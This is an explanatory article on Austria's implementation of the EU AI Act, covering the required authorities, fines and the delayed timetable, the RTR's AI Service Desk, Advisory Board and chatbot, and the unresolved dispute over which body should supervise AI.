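# How Austria is implementing the EU AI Act: the RTR's AI Service Desk, the AI Advisory Board and the undecided market surveillance authority

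## What the AI Act requires Austria to set up

The AI Act (in Austria KI-Verordnung or KI-VO) is the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. It came into force on 1 August 2024 and applies directly in every member state, but each state has to choose the authorities that enforce it. As a first step, Austria created an AI Service Desk (KI-Servicestelle) and an AI Advisory Board (KI-Beirat) in 2024 at the Rundfunk und Telekom Regulierungs-GmbH (RTR), the state-owned company that supports the country's media and telecoms regulators. Both can inform and advise, but not give companies orders. The deadline for naming authorities with that power passed on 2 August 2025, and in late November 2026 the governing parties were still negotiating.

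The Act sorts AI by risk. It bans some practices, places strict requirements on high-risk systems, and requires transparency about certain others, such as systems that generate images or text. High-risk systems fall under two annexes. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing. Annex I lists EU product laws, such as those on toys, lifts and medical devices, and an AI system that is a safety component of such a product can count as high-risk. Most duties fall on the provider, who develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name. Others fall on the deployer, the company or public body that uses it. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, the large models that chatbots and many other applications run on.

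### Why a directly applicable law still needs a national one

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it binds companies and public bodies directly, whereas a directive would first have to be written into Austrian law. An Austrian employer, for example, has had to comply with the Act's original bans since 2 February 2025, regardless of what the Austrian parliament has passed.

The regulation leaves open which Austrian authority may enforce it against that employer. National administrative law must give an authority the task, the staff and the money, and set out how it hears the employer and how the employer can appeal. Data protection works the same way. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies directly, and an Austrian statute makes the Datenschutzbehörde (DSB) the authority that enforces it.

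Austria does not yet have a law implementing the AI Act (Durchführungsgesetz), but Germany does. According to the German government bill, Deutscher Bundestag's *Drucksache 21/4594*, the Act's rules apply directly, but every member state must still establish or name its authorities. The resulting statute, the *KI-Marktüberwachungs-und-Innovationsförderungs-Gesetz* in the Bundesgesetzblatt (2026), names the authorities, with the federal network regulator (Bundesnetzagentur) as the general supervisor. It also provides for measures to support innovation and regulates fines.

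### The authorities

*Article 70*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires each member state to have at least one notifying authority and at least one market surveillance authority. The notifying authority approves and monitors the independent organisations that must assess certain high-risk AI systems before they go on sale. The market surveillance authority oversees AI systems that are on the market or in use.

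Austria may name several market surveillance authorities, but one of them must serve as the single point of contact. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, describes this role in *Single Point of Contact* as the central contact for the Commission's AI Office and other member states' authorities.

Article 70 requires the authorities to work "independently, impartially and without bias". They must have enough permanently available staff with an in-depth understanding of AI technologies, data, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, safety risks and the relevant standards. In a country of nine million people, few existing agencies are likely to have all of this expertise. Each state must review these staffing needs every year and, starting on 2 August 2025, report to the Commission every two years on the authorities' funding and staff.

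Member states largely decide for themselves how to divide the work. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (Pinto, 2025) compares the 14 national plans that were public in July 2025, some of them unofficial drafts. Most plans assigned the notifying role to only a few bodies, divided market surveillance among several, and relied on existing agencies.

### Sector supervisors and Article 74(8)

For some sectors, EU law sets a default authority. Under *Article 74*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, the authority that already supervises toys or medical devices also supervises the high-risk AI in them. Austria has many such authorities. Their responsibilities are listed product by product in the 98-page annex to the country's market surveillance strategy, *Nationale Marktüberwachungsstrategie der Republik Österreich 2026 bis 2029* (2026), from BEV, the federal office for metrology and surveying.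 The financial supervisor is by default responsible for high-risk AI that banks and other financial institutions use in direct connection with their financial services. In both cases, a state may choose a different authority if it ensures coordination.

These defaults leave out much of the Act, including its rules on AI in recruitment and education, most of its bans and its transparency rules. Those parts have no supervisor until Austria names one.

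Paragraph 8 of Article 74 restricts the state's choice for the uses in which AI meets the coercive power of the state, the courts or elections. It covers four groups of high-risk systems:

- biometric systems (point 1 of Annex III), but only in so far as they serve law enforcement, border management, or justice and democracy;
- systems for law enforcement (point 6);
- systems for migration, asylum and border control (point 7);
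- systems for the administration of justice and democratic processes (point 8).

For these, a member state has two options. It can appoint the data protection authority competent under the GDPR or under Directive (EU) 2016/680, the EU's data protection law for police and criminal justice. Or it can choose a different body, as long as that body meets the conditions in Articles 41 to 44 of the same directive. Those articles require the authority to be completely independent, with its own staff and budget. Its members must not take instructions from anyone. They are appointed through a transparent procedure for at least four years and can be dismissed early only on narrow grounds such as serious misconduct.

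Article 74(8) therefore requires a certain level of independence but does not reserve the job for one institution. The DSB already qualifies. Any other authority would need a statute that gives it equivalent guarantees, and a department under a minister's orders would not qualify. The paragraph does not cover the rest of Annex III, such as recruitment software or exam grading, where only the general independence rule of Article 70 applies. Both points matter for the Austrian dispute, in which the DSB has put forward its own reading of the provision.

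Whichever body becomes the market surveillance authority can require providers of high-risk systems to give it full access to their documentation and to the data sets they used for training and testing, where it needs this for its task. It can also obtain the source code by making a reasoned request, but only if it needs the code to judge whether the system complies with the Act and tests based on the provider's data and documents have not settled the matter.

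### Checking products and protecting rights

Market surveillance is part of product law. The authority checks whether an AI system meets the Act's requirements and can order the company to correct a system that does not, withdraw it from sale or recall it. If recruitment software kept rejecting older applicants, for example, the authority would examine the quality of its training data, its documentation and the arrangements for human oversight. Equality bodies and courts would decide whether a particular applicant suffered unlawful discrimination, under laws that long predate the AI Act.

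Article 77 required each state to publish, by 2 November 2024, a list of the bodies that enforce EU law on fundamental rights. Austria's government published its list on its digital portal. Digital Austria's *Article 77 AI Act* includes the Ombudsman Board, the DSB and, from January 2025, the Parliamentary Data Protection Committee. Listing adds a right to information to the powers a body already has under national law, but creates no new office or duty to act. The market surveillance authority must also tell these bodies about serious incidents and about systems that endanger fundamental rights.

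In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed how listed bodies obtain that information. Under the old wording, which the European Commission's *Article 77* still shows, a listed body could demand documentation on Annex III systems and only had to inform the market surveillance authority. It now sends its request to that authority, which must hand over the material and, where necessary, obtain it from the provider or deployer. The bodies keep any powers other laws give them to approach companies directly. But in a country without a general market surveillance authority, they have nobody to send the new request to for much of Annex III. They face the same problem when the documents do not suffice and they want a technical test, because those requests have always gone through that authority.

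Complaints also depend on the market surveillance authority. Article 85 entitles people and organisations to complain to it about a breach of the Act, and it can open an investigation on that basis, as RTR's *FAQ* explains. The authority must take complaints into account in its work, but Article 85 does not guarantee complainants a ruling on their case.

### Fines

Article 99, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII* reproduces in its amended form, sets three ceilings:

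- EUR 35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for banned practices;
- EUR 15 million or 3% for breaches of most other duties of providers, deployers and certifiers, including the transparency rules;
- EUR 7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities or certifiers incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

The higher figure applies to large companies and the lower one to small and medium-sized companies. A group with a turnover of EUR 1 billion risks a fine of up to EUR 70 million for a banned practice, while a start-up with a turnover of EUR 10 million risks up to EUR 700,000. The Digital Omnibus extended the lower limit to "small mid-caps", firms that have just outgrown the small-business category, except for banned practices. A small mid-cap with a turnover of EUR 100 million faces a fine of up to EUR 3 million for neglecting its duties as a provider and up to EUR 35 million for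 a banned practice.

These are maximums, and each member state must lay down its own penalty rules for infringements of the Act and notify them to the Commission. It decides whether an authority or a court imposes the fines, and how far public bodies are liable. It must also deal with duties for which Article 99 names no amount. For example, the RTR points out that the Act itself prescribes no fine for breaches of Article 4, on the AI literacy of staff.

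### What the Commission enforces itself

Only the European Commission can enforce the rules for general-purpose models, which it does through its AI Office. Austrian authorities will not supervise the models themselves. Under *Article 101* of the AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules, withholding documents or refusing access to the model for an evaluation.

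The Digital Omnibus also made the AI Office the sole supervisor of certain AI systems, meaning finished applications rather than the models underneath. The AI Office oversees a system when the same company or corporate group developed both the system and its general-purpose model. It also oversees AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine, as defined in EU law on digital services. The European Parliament and Council left some same-developer systems to national supervisors: AI in Annex I products, in critical infrastructure and in the administration of justice, and systems that police, border authorities or financial institutions provide, in so far as those systems fall under Article 74(6), on financial supervision.

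In general, the AI Office supervises a model developer that offers its own chatbot, while the Austrian authority supervises a Viennese start-up that builds a recruitment tool on that developer's model. The Austrian authority also supervises an Austrian employer who uses the chatbot at work, because the AI Office covers deployers only when they belong to the provider's own group.

Even where the AI Office supervises companies itself, it needs a counterpart in each country. It informs the national market surveillance authority before inspecting a company's premises, and national authorities must help if the company resists, with the police if necessary. A national authority that suspects a breach by a company under the AI Office's supervision can ask the Office to look into it, and the Office has four months to say whether it will act. The authority sends such requests through the single point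 of contact.

### The sandbox and the new timetable

Article 57 also requires each member state's authorities to set up at least one AI regulatory sandbox, alone or jointly with other states. In a sandbox, a company develops and tests a new AI system for a limited time, under an authority's supervision and according to a plan they have both agreed to. If personal data are involved, the data protection authority takes part. The Digital Omnibus moved the deadline for setting up the sandbox from 2 August 2026 to 2 August 2027.

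The Omnibus's largest change was to delay the high-risk rules. Requirements for Annex III systems now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in Annex I products start on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. Systems on the market before these dates remain largely exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

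The requirement to mark AI-generated content has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. Legislators gave providers of systems already on the market by then only until 2 December 2026 to comply. Two new bans also took effect on 2 December, one on AI that produces sexual images of real people without their consent and one on AI that produces child sexual abuse material.

The table shows the situation as of 5 December 2026. The dates for the chapters on authorities and penalties come from Article 113, in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

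| Date | Duty or rule | Effect of the Digital Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| 2 November 2024 | Austria publishes its list of fundamental rights authorities (Art. 77) | Date unchanged |
| 2 February 2025 | Original bans and AI literacy duty apply (Arts. 4, 5) | Date unchanged, literacy duty softened |
| 2 August 2025 | Austria has its authorities and single point of contact (Art. 70) and penalty rules (Art. 99); rules for general-purpose models apply | Date unchanged |
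| 2 August 2026 | Market surveillance powers, complaints and transparency rules apply (Arts. 74, 85, 50); Commission can fine model providers (Art. 101) | Date unchanged |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking duty reaches older generative systems; two new bans apply | New |
| 2 August 2027 | Austria has a working sandbox (Art. 57) | Was 2 August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for Annex III high-risk systems apply | Was 2 August 2026 |
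| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk AI in Annex I products apply | Was 2 August 2027 |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk systems meant for public authorities comply, including older ones | Date unchanged |

The legislators gave two main reasons for postponing the high-risk rules: technical standards were late, and member states were late in setting up their authorities. The postponement gave companies more time but left the member states' own deadline of 2 August 2025 unchanged.

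## From Tursky's plan for an AI authority to the AI Service Desk and Advisory Board, 2023 to 2024

Austria started preparing for the AI Act before the EU had agreed on the final text. Florian Tursky, the state secretary responsible for digitalisation and telecoms in the finance ministry, was in charge. He belonged to the conservative People's Party (ÖVP), which then governed with the Greens. Tursky (2024) later told the National Council, the lower house of parliament, that when he first met his EU counterparts in June 2022, the AI Act was a minor item on the agenda and the Austrian media had no interest in it. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 changed this.

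Tursky wanted an AI authority mainly to help Austrian companies. He argued that large technology groups could pay hundreds of lawyers to check whether a product complied with the Act, but small and medium-sized firms needed a public body to give them legal certainty. He also hoped that Austria would be able to certify AI systems early, so that companies could launch products there with certification valid throughout the EU. However, the AI Act generally leaves certification to independent organisations.

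### The AI package of September 2023

On 20 September 2023 Magnus Brunner, the finance minister, and Leonore Gewessler, whose ministry covered innovation and technology, brought a package of AI measures to the cabinet. They expected the EU rules in early 2025. In the Bundeskanzleramt's *KI-Maßnahmenpaket* (2023), they argued that Austria could not wait that long because by then AI would be many times more capable, and countless algorithms would be on the European market without anyone knowing what was in them.

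The package had a chapter headed "AI authority", but the ministers planned only an advice office for the time being. The RTR would set up a service desk on behalf of the finance ministry and advise on the legal framework for AI. The ministries would plan the authority in the AI Policy Forum, where they coordinate their AI policy. They would settle its powers and resources with outside lawyers once the AI Act was in force. The ministers did not name a candidate for the role or a date for the decision.

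They also promised to revise the 2021 national AI strategy by mid-2024, teach the public the basics of AI, and develop a labelling requirement for AI, particularly in public administration, before the EU's requirement took effect. Ministries were to pay for all this by reallocating money within their existing budgets.

The finance ministry began work on the desk before parliament had a text to vote on. Slides RTR (2023) presented on 14 December 2023 mention the ministry's kick-off event for the desk. The government also presented the members of the future Advisory Board that month.

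### The law and the objections to it

Eva-Maria Himmelbauer (ÖVP) and Süleyman Zorba (Greens) submitted the bill to parliament as members' motion 3821/A on 15 December 2023, one week after EU negotiators had reached political agreement on the AI Act. *Bundesgesetz, mit dem das KommAustria-Gesetz und das Telekommunikationsgesetz 2021 geändert werden* (Himmelbauer and Zorba, 2023) proposed adding the desk and the board to the existing KommAustria-Gesetz (KOG), which governs the media authority KommAustria and the RTR, and to the Telekommunikationsgesetz 2021 (TKG), the telecoms law.

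According to the explanatory notes, the desk would be a good starting point but would not pre-empt the choice of an authority under the AI Act, and a later law would set up the authorities.

According to the Nationalrat's *Bericht des Verfassungsausschusses*, only the governing ÖVP and Greens voted for the motion in the constitutional committee on 22 January 2024, while the Social Democrats (SPÖ), the right-wing Freedom Party (FPÖ) and the liberal NEOS voted against it. The SPÖ and NEOS have governed with the ÖVP since March 2025, so two of the parties now negotiating over the authority originally opposed the desk.

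The National Council passed the bill on 31 January 2024, and the Federal Council, the upper house, debated it on 15 February. It became law as Federal Law Gazette I No. 6/2024. The motion had set 1 January 2024 as the desk's start date, which passed before either house voted.

Committee members asked whether Austria should act before the European Parliament had adopted the AI Act. Himmelbauer (2024) replied in the National Council that companies' main duties, such as classifying systems and informing users, were already known and that it made sense to help companies prepare. Douglas Hoyos-Trauttmansdorff of NEOS criticised Austria for being late with EU digital laws, citing the Data Governance Act, which deals with sharing data. Tursky admitted the delay on that law but said Austria was early this time, although eighteen months later the country missed the AI Act's deadline for naming authorities.

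Other critics wanted a role for the social partners, the organisations that represent Austria's employers and employees. Tursky called this a misunderstanding, saying that the board was there to give the desk scientific advice, while the social partners would help revise the AI strategy. Himmelbauer announced a separate forum for the chambers of commerce and labour, non-profit organisations and other associations.

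The most detailed objection came from the SPÖ in the Federal Council. Sascha Obrecht (2024) argued that the desk would help companies to use AI but offer nothing to the people affected by it. He gave three examples:

- a civil engineer whose application an algorithm rejects because, in its historical data, the job went to men;
- a traveller who sees the price of a flight rise from €190 to €430 after booking a hotel in the same browser;
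- the parents of a teenage girl whose schoolmates have used AI to turn her photo into sexualised images.

He predicted that all of them would go to the desk for help and that the desk would tell them it was not responsible. As evidence that the risk was real, he cited a chatbot of the public employment service that had suggested philosophy or design to young women and technical jobs to men.

Obrecht read the statute somewhat too narrowly. It describes the telecoms division's support and advice as being "for the public", so the desk may also answer consumers' questions. But the topics the statute lists are mostly rules for companies and public bodies, and nothing in it allows the desk to investigate companies or give them orders. Obrecht was right about that, and in 2026 the desk could not accept complaints.

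In reply, Tursky (2024) pointed to another EU law for disputes with online platforms, the Digital Services Act, which KommAustria enforces in Austria. For AI in recruitment, he said people would be able to turn to the desk once it had become the AI authority and could rely on the AI Act. He did not claim that the desk could already help in such cases. Zorba (2024) also expected the desk to take on certification and market surveillance in the more distant future.

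Both politicians therefore described the desk as the beginnings of an authority, although the motion Zorba had signed left that decision to a later law. *Artificial Intelligence*, a page on the government's Digital Austria website, states that the AI Act provides for a national body to coordinate and monitor the rules and that in Austria this is the AI Service Desk. But further down, the page correctly explains that the authorities still have to be designated and that the desk will supply them with expertise.

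### What the desk may do and who can instruct it

The law divides the desk between the RTR's two divisions, whose managing directors are jointly responsible for it. The main provisions are § 20c KOG and § 194a TKG. The committee's report mentions no amendments to the motion. The current § 20c, as Jusline reproduces it, still has the motion's wording on cooperating with KommAustria and creating the board.

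Under § 20c, the media division advises public and private organisations on using AI in the media. It publishes guides and examples of good practice, carries out studies, holds events and stays in regular contact with media companies. Under § 194a, the telecoms and post division covers at least five subjects:

- the rules for developing and using AI in companies and public bodies;
- the rules for technical documentation, including information for users;
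- knowledge about AI and the markets for it;
- the effects of AI on cybersecurity;
- AI already in use in high-risk areas.

Because AI affects many fields, § 194a also gives the desk a coordinating role. In practice, media companies contact the media division, and everyone else contacts the telecoms division. The RTR must also run an information portal on AI projects, especially publicly funded ones. Federal funding bodies must ensure that their recipients supply the data.

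Three different office-holders supervise the desk, depending on the subject. Each can give the RTR instructions but must state reasons.

| Subject | Supervisor | Must instructions be in writing and published? |
|---|---|---|
| AI questions directly linked to KommAustria's regulation of electronic media or its media funding | Chair of KommAustria | No |
| Other AI questions in the media | Federal Chancellor | Yes |
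| Work of the telecoms and post division | Finance minister | Yes |

The split is meant to protect the independence of media regulation. If the desk advises a broadcaster on using AI for editorial content, for example, no minister should be able to influence the advice. The desk needs the agreement of KommAustria's chair before doing such work. According to the motion's notes, it also needs this agreement before informing the public about an acute case of AI-generated fake news.

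When the work of the RTR's telecoms division touches on the media or diversity of opinion, its managing director must also reach agreement with the director of the media division. Himmelbauer and Zorba explained the rule by pointing to the "sensitivity" of the organisational structure. The cabinet had demanded in September 2023 that the agreement be in writing, but the statute does not specify a form.

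Most of the AI Service Desk's work is subject to instructions from the finance minister or the Chancellor. That may suit an advice office, but the AI Act requires an enforcement authority to be independent, most strictly for AI in policing, migration and justice. To turn the desk into that authority, parliament would therefore have to change how it is supervised as well as give it enforcement powers.

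The desk currently has none of a market surveillance authority's powers. Its advice does not bind a future authority either, because the statute does not make it binding.

The federal budget provides €700,000 a year for the desk and the board, of which €500,000 comes from the finance minister for the telecoms division and €200,000 from the Chancellor for the media division. This has to cover staff, studies, events and the board's expenses. From 2026 the sum is indexed to consumer prices. When the opposition asked about funding, Himmelbauer replied that the money came on top of the RTR's existing budget. The RTR must submit an annual plan to its supervisory board and, by 30 April of the following year, report to the Chancellor and the finance minister on how it spent the money.

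### The AI Advisory Board

The board advises both the RTR and the members of the government who deal with AI. Paragraph 6 of § 20c gives it four tasks:

- to inform and advise them on current developments in AI, including ethical and social questions;
- to follow the technology inside and outside the EU and assess the opportunities and challenges for Austria;
- to help them set priorities and concentrate on the most important subjects;
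- to advise the government, through the AI Policy Forum, on developing and carrying out the national AI strategy.

The board can adopt recommendations, but the statute does not oblige it to publish them or the government to respond.

The Chancellor appoints three of the AI Advisory Board's eleven members and the finance minister eight, each for four years. The members must have excellent knowledge of ethics, research, economics, law or technology. They elect a chair and a deputy chair by simple majority, with at least two thirds of them present. The RTR reimburses their travel and other expenses, but the statute does not provide for a fee.

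The government chose most of them before the law existed. When the European Audiovisual Observatory, a Council of Europe body that follows media law, reported on the plans, seven of the eleven already had their appointments. The undated list on Digital Austria's website names all eleven:

- from universities and research: Horst Bischof (TU Graz), Markus Fallenböck (University of Graz), Nikolaus Forgó (University of Vienna), Sabine Köszegi (TU Wien) and Walter Peissl (Academy of Sciences);
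- from AI and engineering organisations: Jeannette Gorzala (AI Austria), Bernhard Moser (ASAI, the Austrian Society for Artificial Intelligence), Clara Neppel (IEEE Technology Centre) and Carina Zehetmaier (Women in AI);
- from the Federal Chancellery: Erich Albrechtowitz;
- from the news agency Austria Presse Agentur: Verena Krawarik.

As Tursky had intended, the list includes nobody from the chambers of commerce or labour. It does include an official from the Chancellery, one of the institutions the board advises.

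### What the desk has done

The desk had a slow start. In May 2024, four and a half months after its official launch, the SPÖ member of parliament Kucharowits (2024), in *KI-Servicestelle*, called the information on its website meagre and said it could not really pass for an information portal. Kucharowits asked the media minister 17 questions, including how many people worked for the desk, whom it had advised and how often the board had met.

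The website has since grown into a practical guide to the Act. Much of the advice concerns Article 4, on AI literacy, which affects almost every company that uses AI at work. RTR tells companies that they may train staff themselves, that no officially recognised certificate exists, and that they do not need to appoint an AI officer. It recommends recording who received training, when, and on what subjects. It also warns that an employer may be liable under Austrian civil law if poorly trained staff cause damage. This advice can help a small firm decide whether to buy an expensive course with a certificate, which is the kind of help Tursky had promised, but a future authority or a court could disagree with RTR.

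The desk's staff also carry out studies and give talks. On 19 December 2024 they presented their work on how Austrian telecoms companies use AI, *Einsatz von KI im österreichischen Telekommunikationssektor* (Kiraly and Schreiber, 2024), which was made available on the desk's website. In October 2025 Schreiber explained to companies what the Act meant for them. Like the 2024 law, his slides, *Der AI Act* (Schreiber, 2025), describe the desk as a point of contact that offers information and support.

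The desk's most unusual product is a public chatbot that answers questions about the AI Act in German. RTR's *AI Act Chatbot* explains that the software draws on the text of the Act and the desk's own publications. When a user asks a question, the software searches these sources for the passages closest in meaning, even if they use different words. It sends those passages and the question to a language model, Mistral Small 3, which writes the answer. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, lets the RTR update the chatbot by adding documents, without retraining the model.

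The method makes it more likely that an answer reflects the law, but the model can still misread a passage, or the search can miss the relevant one. Questions that depend on other laws, such as labour law, are also harder for the chatbot unless the desk has written about them. The RTR describes the answers as initial assistance without legal consequences. It has published the chatbot's code under an open-source licence, so companies and other authorities can reuse it.

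The RTR also examined how the AI Act applies to the chatbot and concluded that it is an AI system, but neither banned nor high-risk, because it is not a safety component and serves none of the uses in Annex III. The transparency rules of Article 50 do apply, since the chatbot communicates with people and generates text. Because it falls under Article 50, it does not qualify for the Act's exemption for open-source systems. The RTR is both the chatbot's provider and its deployer, but it is not the provider of a general-purpose model, because it uses Mistral's model unchanged.

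The RTR tells users that they are dealing with AI and that the answers are AI-generated. The Act also requires providers to mark generated text in a machine-readable way, but the RTR wrote that it could not yet do this without disproportionate effort. It planned to look at the technical options again before the duty took effect. When the extended deadline for existing systems passed on 2 December 2026, Austria still had no authority that could check whether the RTR or any other provider was complying.

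## The missed deadline and the dispute over who should supervise AI, 2024 to July 2026

The AI Act's first deadline for Austrian authorities, 2 November 2024, was the easiest to meet because the government only had to list existing bodies that protect fundamental rights. That year it notified the Commission that the DSB was one of them. Digital Austria invited other organisations to apply for a place on the list by sending the Chancellery a short explanation and a legal basis. The next deadline, 2 August 2025, was harder because the government had to give an authority new powers, staff and money.

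On 20 June 2025 the Rechnungshof (2025), Austria's court of audit, noted that the Chancellery's digitalisation section was in charge of this. The auditors mentioned the August deadline and advised public bodies to prepare for their own duties under the Act. They also wanted these bodies to coordinate closely to avoid duplicating work or judging the same risks differently. The politician responsible was Alexander Pröll (ÖVP), the state secretary for digitalisation.

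In late July, a week before the deadline, Pröll told the newspaper Salzburger Nachrichten that the AI authority would start work in the autumn, although its location was still open, according to a summary by the news aggregator Ground News (2025). According to the blogger Januschewsky (2026) in *KI-Strategie Österreich*, Pröll also said in the same newspaper that Austria was late and that he would have a solution "by the end of the summer". The timetable was very tight because a new authority needs a statute, which meant the government had to agree on a draft, consult on it and take it through both houses of parliament.

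Other countries were late too. Pinto found that a week before the deadline not all member states had formally designated their authorities, and Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that Germany and several others had missed the deadline. Hamburg's data protection commissioner, Thomas Fuchs, complained in HmbBfDI's *Frist zur Benennung von KI-Aufsicht abgelaufen* (2025) that companies and public bodies had no binding contact for questions about the Act. Austrian companies could at least ask the AI Service Desk, though its answers were not binding. Germany had a draft law by autumn 2025 and a statute in 2026.

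### A year without a draft law

Austria's Chancellery had still not presented a draft when the Datenschutzbehörde (DSB) finished its annual report in March 2026. The DSB's *Tätigkeitsbericht 2025* (2026) mentions regular talks with the Chancellery, the justice ministry and "other potential market surveillance authorities", so officials apparently expected more than one authority.

The government had made more progress on another EU digital law, the regulation on political advertising, which has applied in full since October 2025. A ministerial draft made KommAustria the main authority and required it to cooperate with the DSB, which the EU regulation puts in charge of the rules on targeting voters. Supervision of the AI Act could be split in a similar way, but the Act affects far more sectors and ministries.

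On 2 April 2026 Süleyman Zorba, whose Greens were now in opposition, and other members of the National Council sent 15 questions (5638/J) to Vice-Chancellor Andreas Babler (SPÖ), whose ministry covers the media. Among other things, they asked:

- why Austria had not named its authorities, which ministries were involved and what formal steps they had taken since August 2025;
- how much money and how many staff the authorities would get, and whether Austria had reported on this to the Commission;
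- who was checking AI credit assessments at banks and AI in personnel management;
- how the government ensured that its own systems complied with the Act, such as GovGPT, a planned chatbot for civil servants;
- where the AI sandbox would be and who would pay for it.

The question about banks and personnel management concerned high-risk systems, and the requirements for these did not yet apply in April 2026. But the AI Act's bans had applied for more than a year, and Austria had no general authority to enforce them.

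Babler (2026) answered all 15 questions on 2 June in one sentence, saying that his ministry was not responsible for implementing the AI Act in Austria. This was correct, since the Chancellery was in charge and ministers answer parliamentary questions only about their own portfolio. The reply gave Parliament no information about the authorities, their budget or the timetable.

The next day, a speaker in the upper house complained that Austria still lacked the authority that was supposed to give companies legal certainty (Bundesrat transcript, 2026). In the lower house, a speaker claimed that the previous government had almost finished setting it up (Nationalrat transcript). That government, which included the Greens, may have made preparations internally, but in law it left only an advice desk and a statute whose explanatory notes postponed the choice of authority.

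On 30 July 2026 Zorba blamed the lost year on disputes over responsibility and empty promises. He added in a press release that there was no sign of a government bill and that nobody knew when the consultation on a draft would begin (Grüne, 2026).

### Turning the AI Service Desk into an authority

Austria can choose one of four basic models or combine them, because the Act allows several market surveillance authorities. In 2024, Tursky and Zorba both expected the first model, in which the AI Service Desk would grow into the authority. The desk's staff already know the Act, and companies go to them with questions. Germany's draft of autumn 2025 took a comparable route by making the Bundesnetzagentur, which also regulates telecoms, the central AI authority, as the Science Media Center noted in a discussion with legal scholars.

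The model also suits what businesses have asked for. In the summer of 2023, the Economic Chamber (WKO), which represents Austrian companies, called for a strongly service-oriented AI authority that would give companies practical help. WKO (2023) also asked for guidelines, digital tools and at least one sandbox. The Chamber did not name an institution, but the desk comes closest to its description. WKO's *Weißbuch*, a white paper on the sandbox, describes how companies could test AI applications with an authority's support and what the Chamber itself could contribute.

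A company that is unsure whether its recruitment software complies with the Act can currently describe the weak points to the advice desk without risking a fine. It would be more careful with a service-oriented authority if the people advising it could also open proceedings against it. The authority would have to keep advice and enforcement apart, or promise not to use what companies tell it in confidence.

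The bigger obstacle is the desk's lack of independence, since it mostly works under the instructions of the finance minister or the Chancellor. Parliament could solve this by copying Austria's media regulation, where KommAustria decides independently and the RTR supports it. An independent AI commission could use the desk as its office. If the commission also supervised AI in policing, migration and justice, its members would need the stricter guarantees that Article 74(8) requires.

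### One authority for all digital law

The most ambitious proposal, a single digital authority, is older than the AI Act. Forgó, Hutter and Serentschy (2023) recommended it in *Überlegungen zu einer Digital Policy und Regulierung aus einem Guss*, a study of how Austria should organise its digital regulators. The telecoms company A1 Telekom Austria commissioned the study. Nikolaus Forgó is a law professor in Vienna and sits on the AI Advisory Board. Katja Hutter is a professor of innovation in Innsbruck, and Georg Serentschy is a consultant who used to run the RTR's telecoms division.

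The study's main argument is that coordination effort grows faster than the number of authorities, because every authority has to consult every other. Eight authorities form 28 pairs, for example, and a ninth adds eight more. The study therefore advises against creating a new authority for each new EU digital law. It also recommends linking regulation more closely with innovation and industrial policy, because regulation alone does not make Austrian companies competitive.

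Austria would proceed in two stages. It would first set up a digital council, under the political direction of the finance ministry, to advise and to coordinate the existing institutions. Within three years, if possible, the council would become a digital authority with four units:

- one to advise companies and other interested parties;
- one to plan funding projects and perhaps run them;
- one to do strategic planning for the government and others;
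- one to regulate, with powers to decide and enforce.

Forgó and colleagues left open whether to build this on the RTR's telecoms division or create a new body, and suggested deciding by speed, cost and the chances of recruiting people with digital skills. They leaned towards a new body because they thought the culture of existing regulators was hard to change.

They also criticised existing regulators that combine several fields, calling the Bundesnetzagentur's model and Austria's combination of telecoms and media regulation outdated and partly dysfunctional. They said the promised savings never came and the institutions fought over responsibilities. Their own plan would combine even more fields, which is in tension with this criticism. They explain that the older combinations joined sectors with little in common, whereas digital laws overlap constantly. That is plausible, but the study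 gives little evidence that a larger authority would avoid the same conflicts.

The plan also raises a question of impartiality in enforcing the AI Act, because the authority might help fund a start-up's AI product and later have to order the start-up to withdraw it. Parliament would have to separate the regulatory unit strictly from the other three and free it from the finance ministry's direction. A1, which paid for the study, is one of the companies that such an authority would regulate, and the study presents "advise rather than punish" as central to a modern understanding of authorities.

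### Existing supervisors with a coordinator

Under the third model, each existing supervisor would oversee the AI in its own sector, and one of them would be the coordinator and single point of contact. This model is closest to the Act's default rules and to the plans that Pinto found in most other countries. The financial supervisor, for instance, already knows how banks assess borrowers and would only have to learn how to examine the AI.

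Austria's regulators already have an informal forum, the "Netzwerk Digitalisierung". Eight of them signed a declaration on it in November 2024, largely on the DSB's initiative. The members are the DSB, the competition authority, the financial supervisor, KommAustria, the RTR's telecoms division, the Telekom-Control-Kommission and the energy and rail regulators. In December 2025 they decided to also admit the Parliamentary Data Protection Committee. Their heads met twice in 2025.

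In *KI-VO und Datenregulierung*, a talk at the Vienna Chamber of Labour on 19 March 2026, the DSB's head, Schmidl (2026), said the network was meant to exchange information and, where possible, avoid contradictory decisions. He expected cooperation between the market surveillance authorities to be decisive for enforcing the AI Act. The network could help with this, but it is an informal group, so the implementing law would have to settle which authority handles a disputed case.

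Such disputes are likely. In October 2025 the DSB decided a complaint by a person who wanted to know how a credit agency had calculated their scores. It ruled that the agency's answer was incomplete and hard to understand. If the agency's software is a high-risk AI system, such a complaint will also raise questions under the AI Act about training data, documentation and human oversight from December 2027. The financial supervisor is the default authority for banks, but a credit agency is not a bank, so those questions would probably go to a different authority. The DSB would remain responsible for data protection.

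Each supervisor would also need AI specialists, who are scarce, and some areas, such as public administration, have no obvious supervisor. A draft amendment to the general law on administrative procedure would regulate chatbots in official proceedings and allow fully automated decisions. In its comments on the draft, the digital rights group epicenter.works warned that language models invent facts, produce results that are hard to trace and can be systematically biased. It also criticised Austria for still having no independent supervisor for AI in public administration. This is an argument against any model in which a minister can instruct the authority, since the authority would also have to check ministries.

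### A larger role for the data protection authority

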